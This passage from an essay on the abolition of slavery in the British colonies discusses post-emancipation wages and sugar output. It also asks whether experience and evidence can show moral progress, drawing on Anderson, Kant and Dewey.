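It is less clear how well the freed people lived. Emmer thinks their standard of living, life expectancy and education got worse. But he also says that once they left the plantations, nobody recorded their births, deaths or incomes, so it is hard to see how he could know this.

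The economic study *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) has better evidence on wages. It compares 14 British West Indian colonies between 1838 and 1913, when sugar prices collapsed. The sugar industry declined most in the colonies where sugar grew badly. Planters there lost power, and the laws and institutions they had used to keep wages low became less harsh. Wages rose by 20 percent, and the share of people in prison halved. In the colonies that suited sugar best, the planters kept their power and wages fell by 24 percent.

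People also learned more about what freedom requires. In 1833 a reasonable person might have thought that a man was free if nobody owned him, even if he had to work up to 45 hours a week without pay for his former owner. By 1838 few abolitionists thought so. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that by disputing the terms of their work, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom than many white abolitionists' purely moral arguments would have given them. Here experience made a precept's content clearer to people who already accepted it.

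The fall in sugar output after emancipation was no reason to doubt that no one may be owned. The abolitionists' forecast about sugar was wrong, but the precept itself implies nothing about sugar. When a thief reforms, his income usually drops, and nobody thinks this counts against honesty. Output fell partly because people could now refuse work their owners had forced them to do. Jamaica's slave population had also shrunk, from about 346,000 in 1817 to 307,000 in 1832, largely because so many slaves died.

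A planter could reply that the comparison with theft assumes that the labour was never his, which is what is in dispute. He would be right, and the argument is again circular, because anyone who thinks justice was worth the lost sugar has already decided that slavery was unjust.

But the planter has a standard too, and people can examine it. He would not agree to be owned himself, however much sugar it produced. His figures also leave out the lives of about nine-tenths of the island's people. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change in moral beliefs by how it came about. If people changed their minds through a process that reduces bias, or through experiments in living, we have a reason to think they made progress without assuming that our present view is correct. A sceptic can ask how we know which processes reduce bias. Still, most people, including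 many who disagree about the verdict, accept that a judge should hear both sides, and planters had tried hard to ensure that nobody heard the slaves.

It is hard to think of a result that should have changed an abolitionist's mind about the precept itself. If the freed people had gone hungry, that would have been a reason to give them food or land, not to sell them again. If sugar output had doubled after emancipation, that would not have made owning people before 1834 any more wrong. In this respect Kant described the precept better than Dewey did, since hardly anyone now treats it as a hypothesis.

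However, many people who tolerated slavery did not reject the precept outright. They thought that black people would not work without the whip, would murder their masters, or could not look after families, so freeing them would be reckless. Evidence could refute these beliefs, and in the British colonies it largely did.

Other governments seem to have drawn the same distinction. According to Marques, none of them fully copied Britain's method, which people had come to see as one to avoid, and Britain itself freed the slaves of India gradually and without paying their owners. But Western governments continued to abolish slavery.
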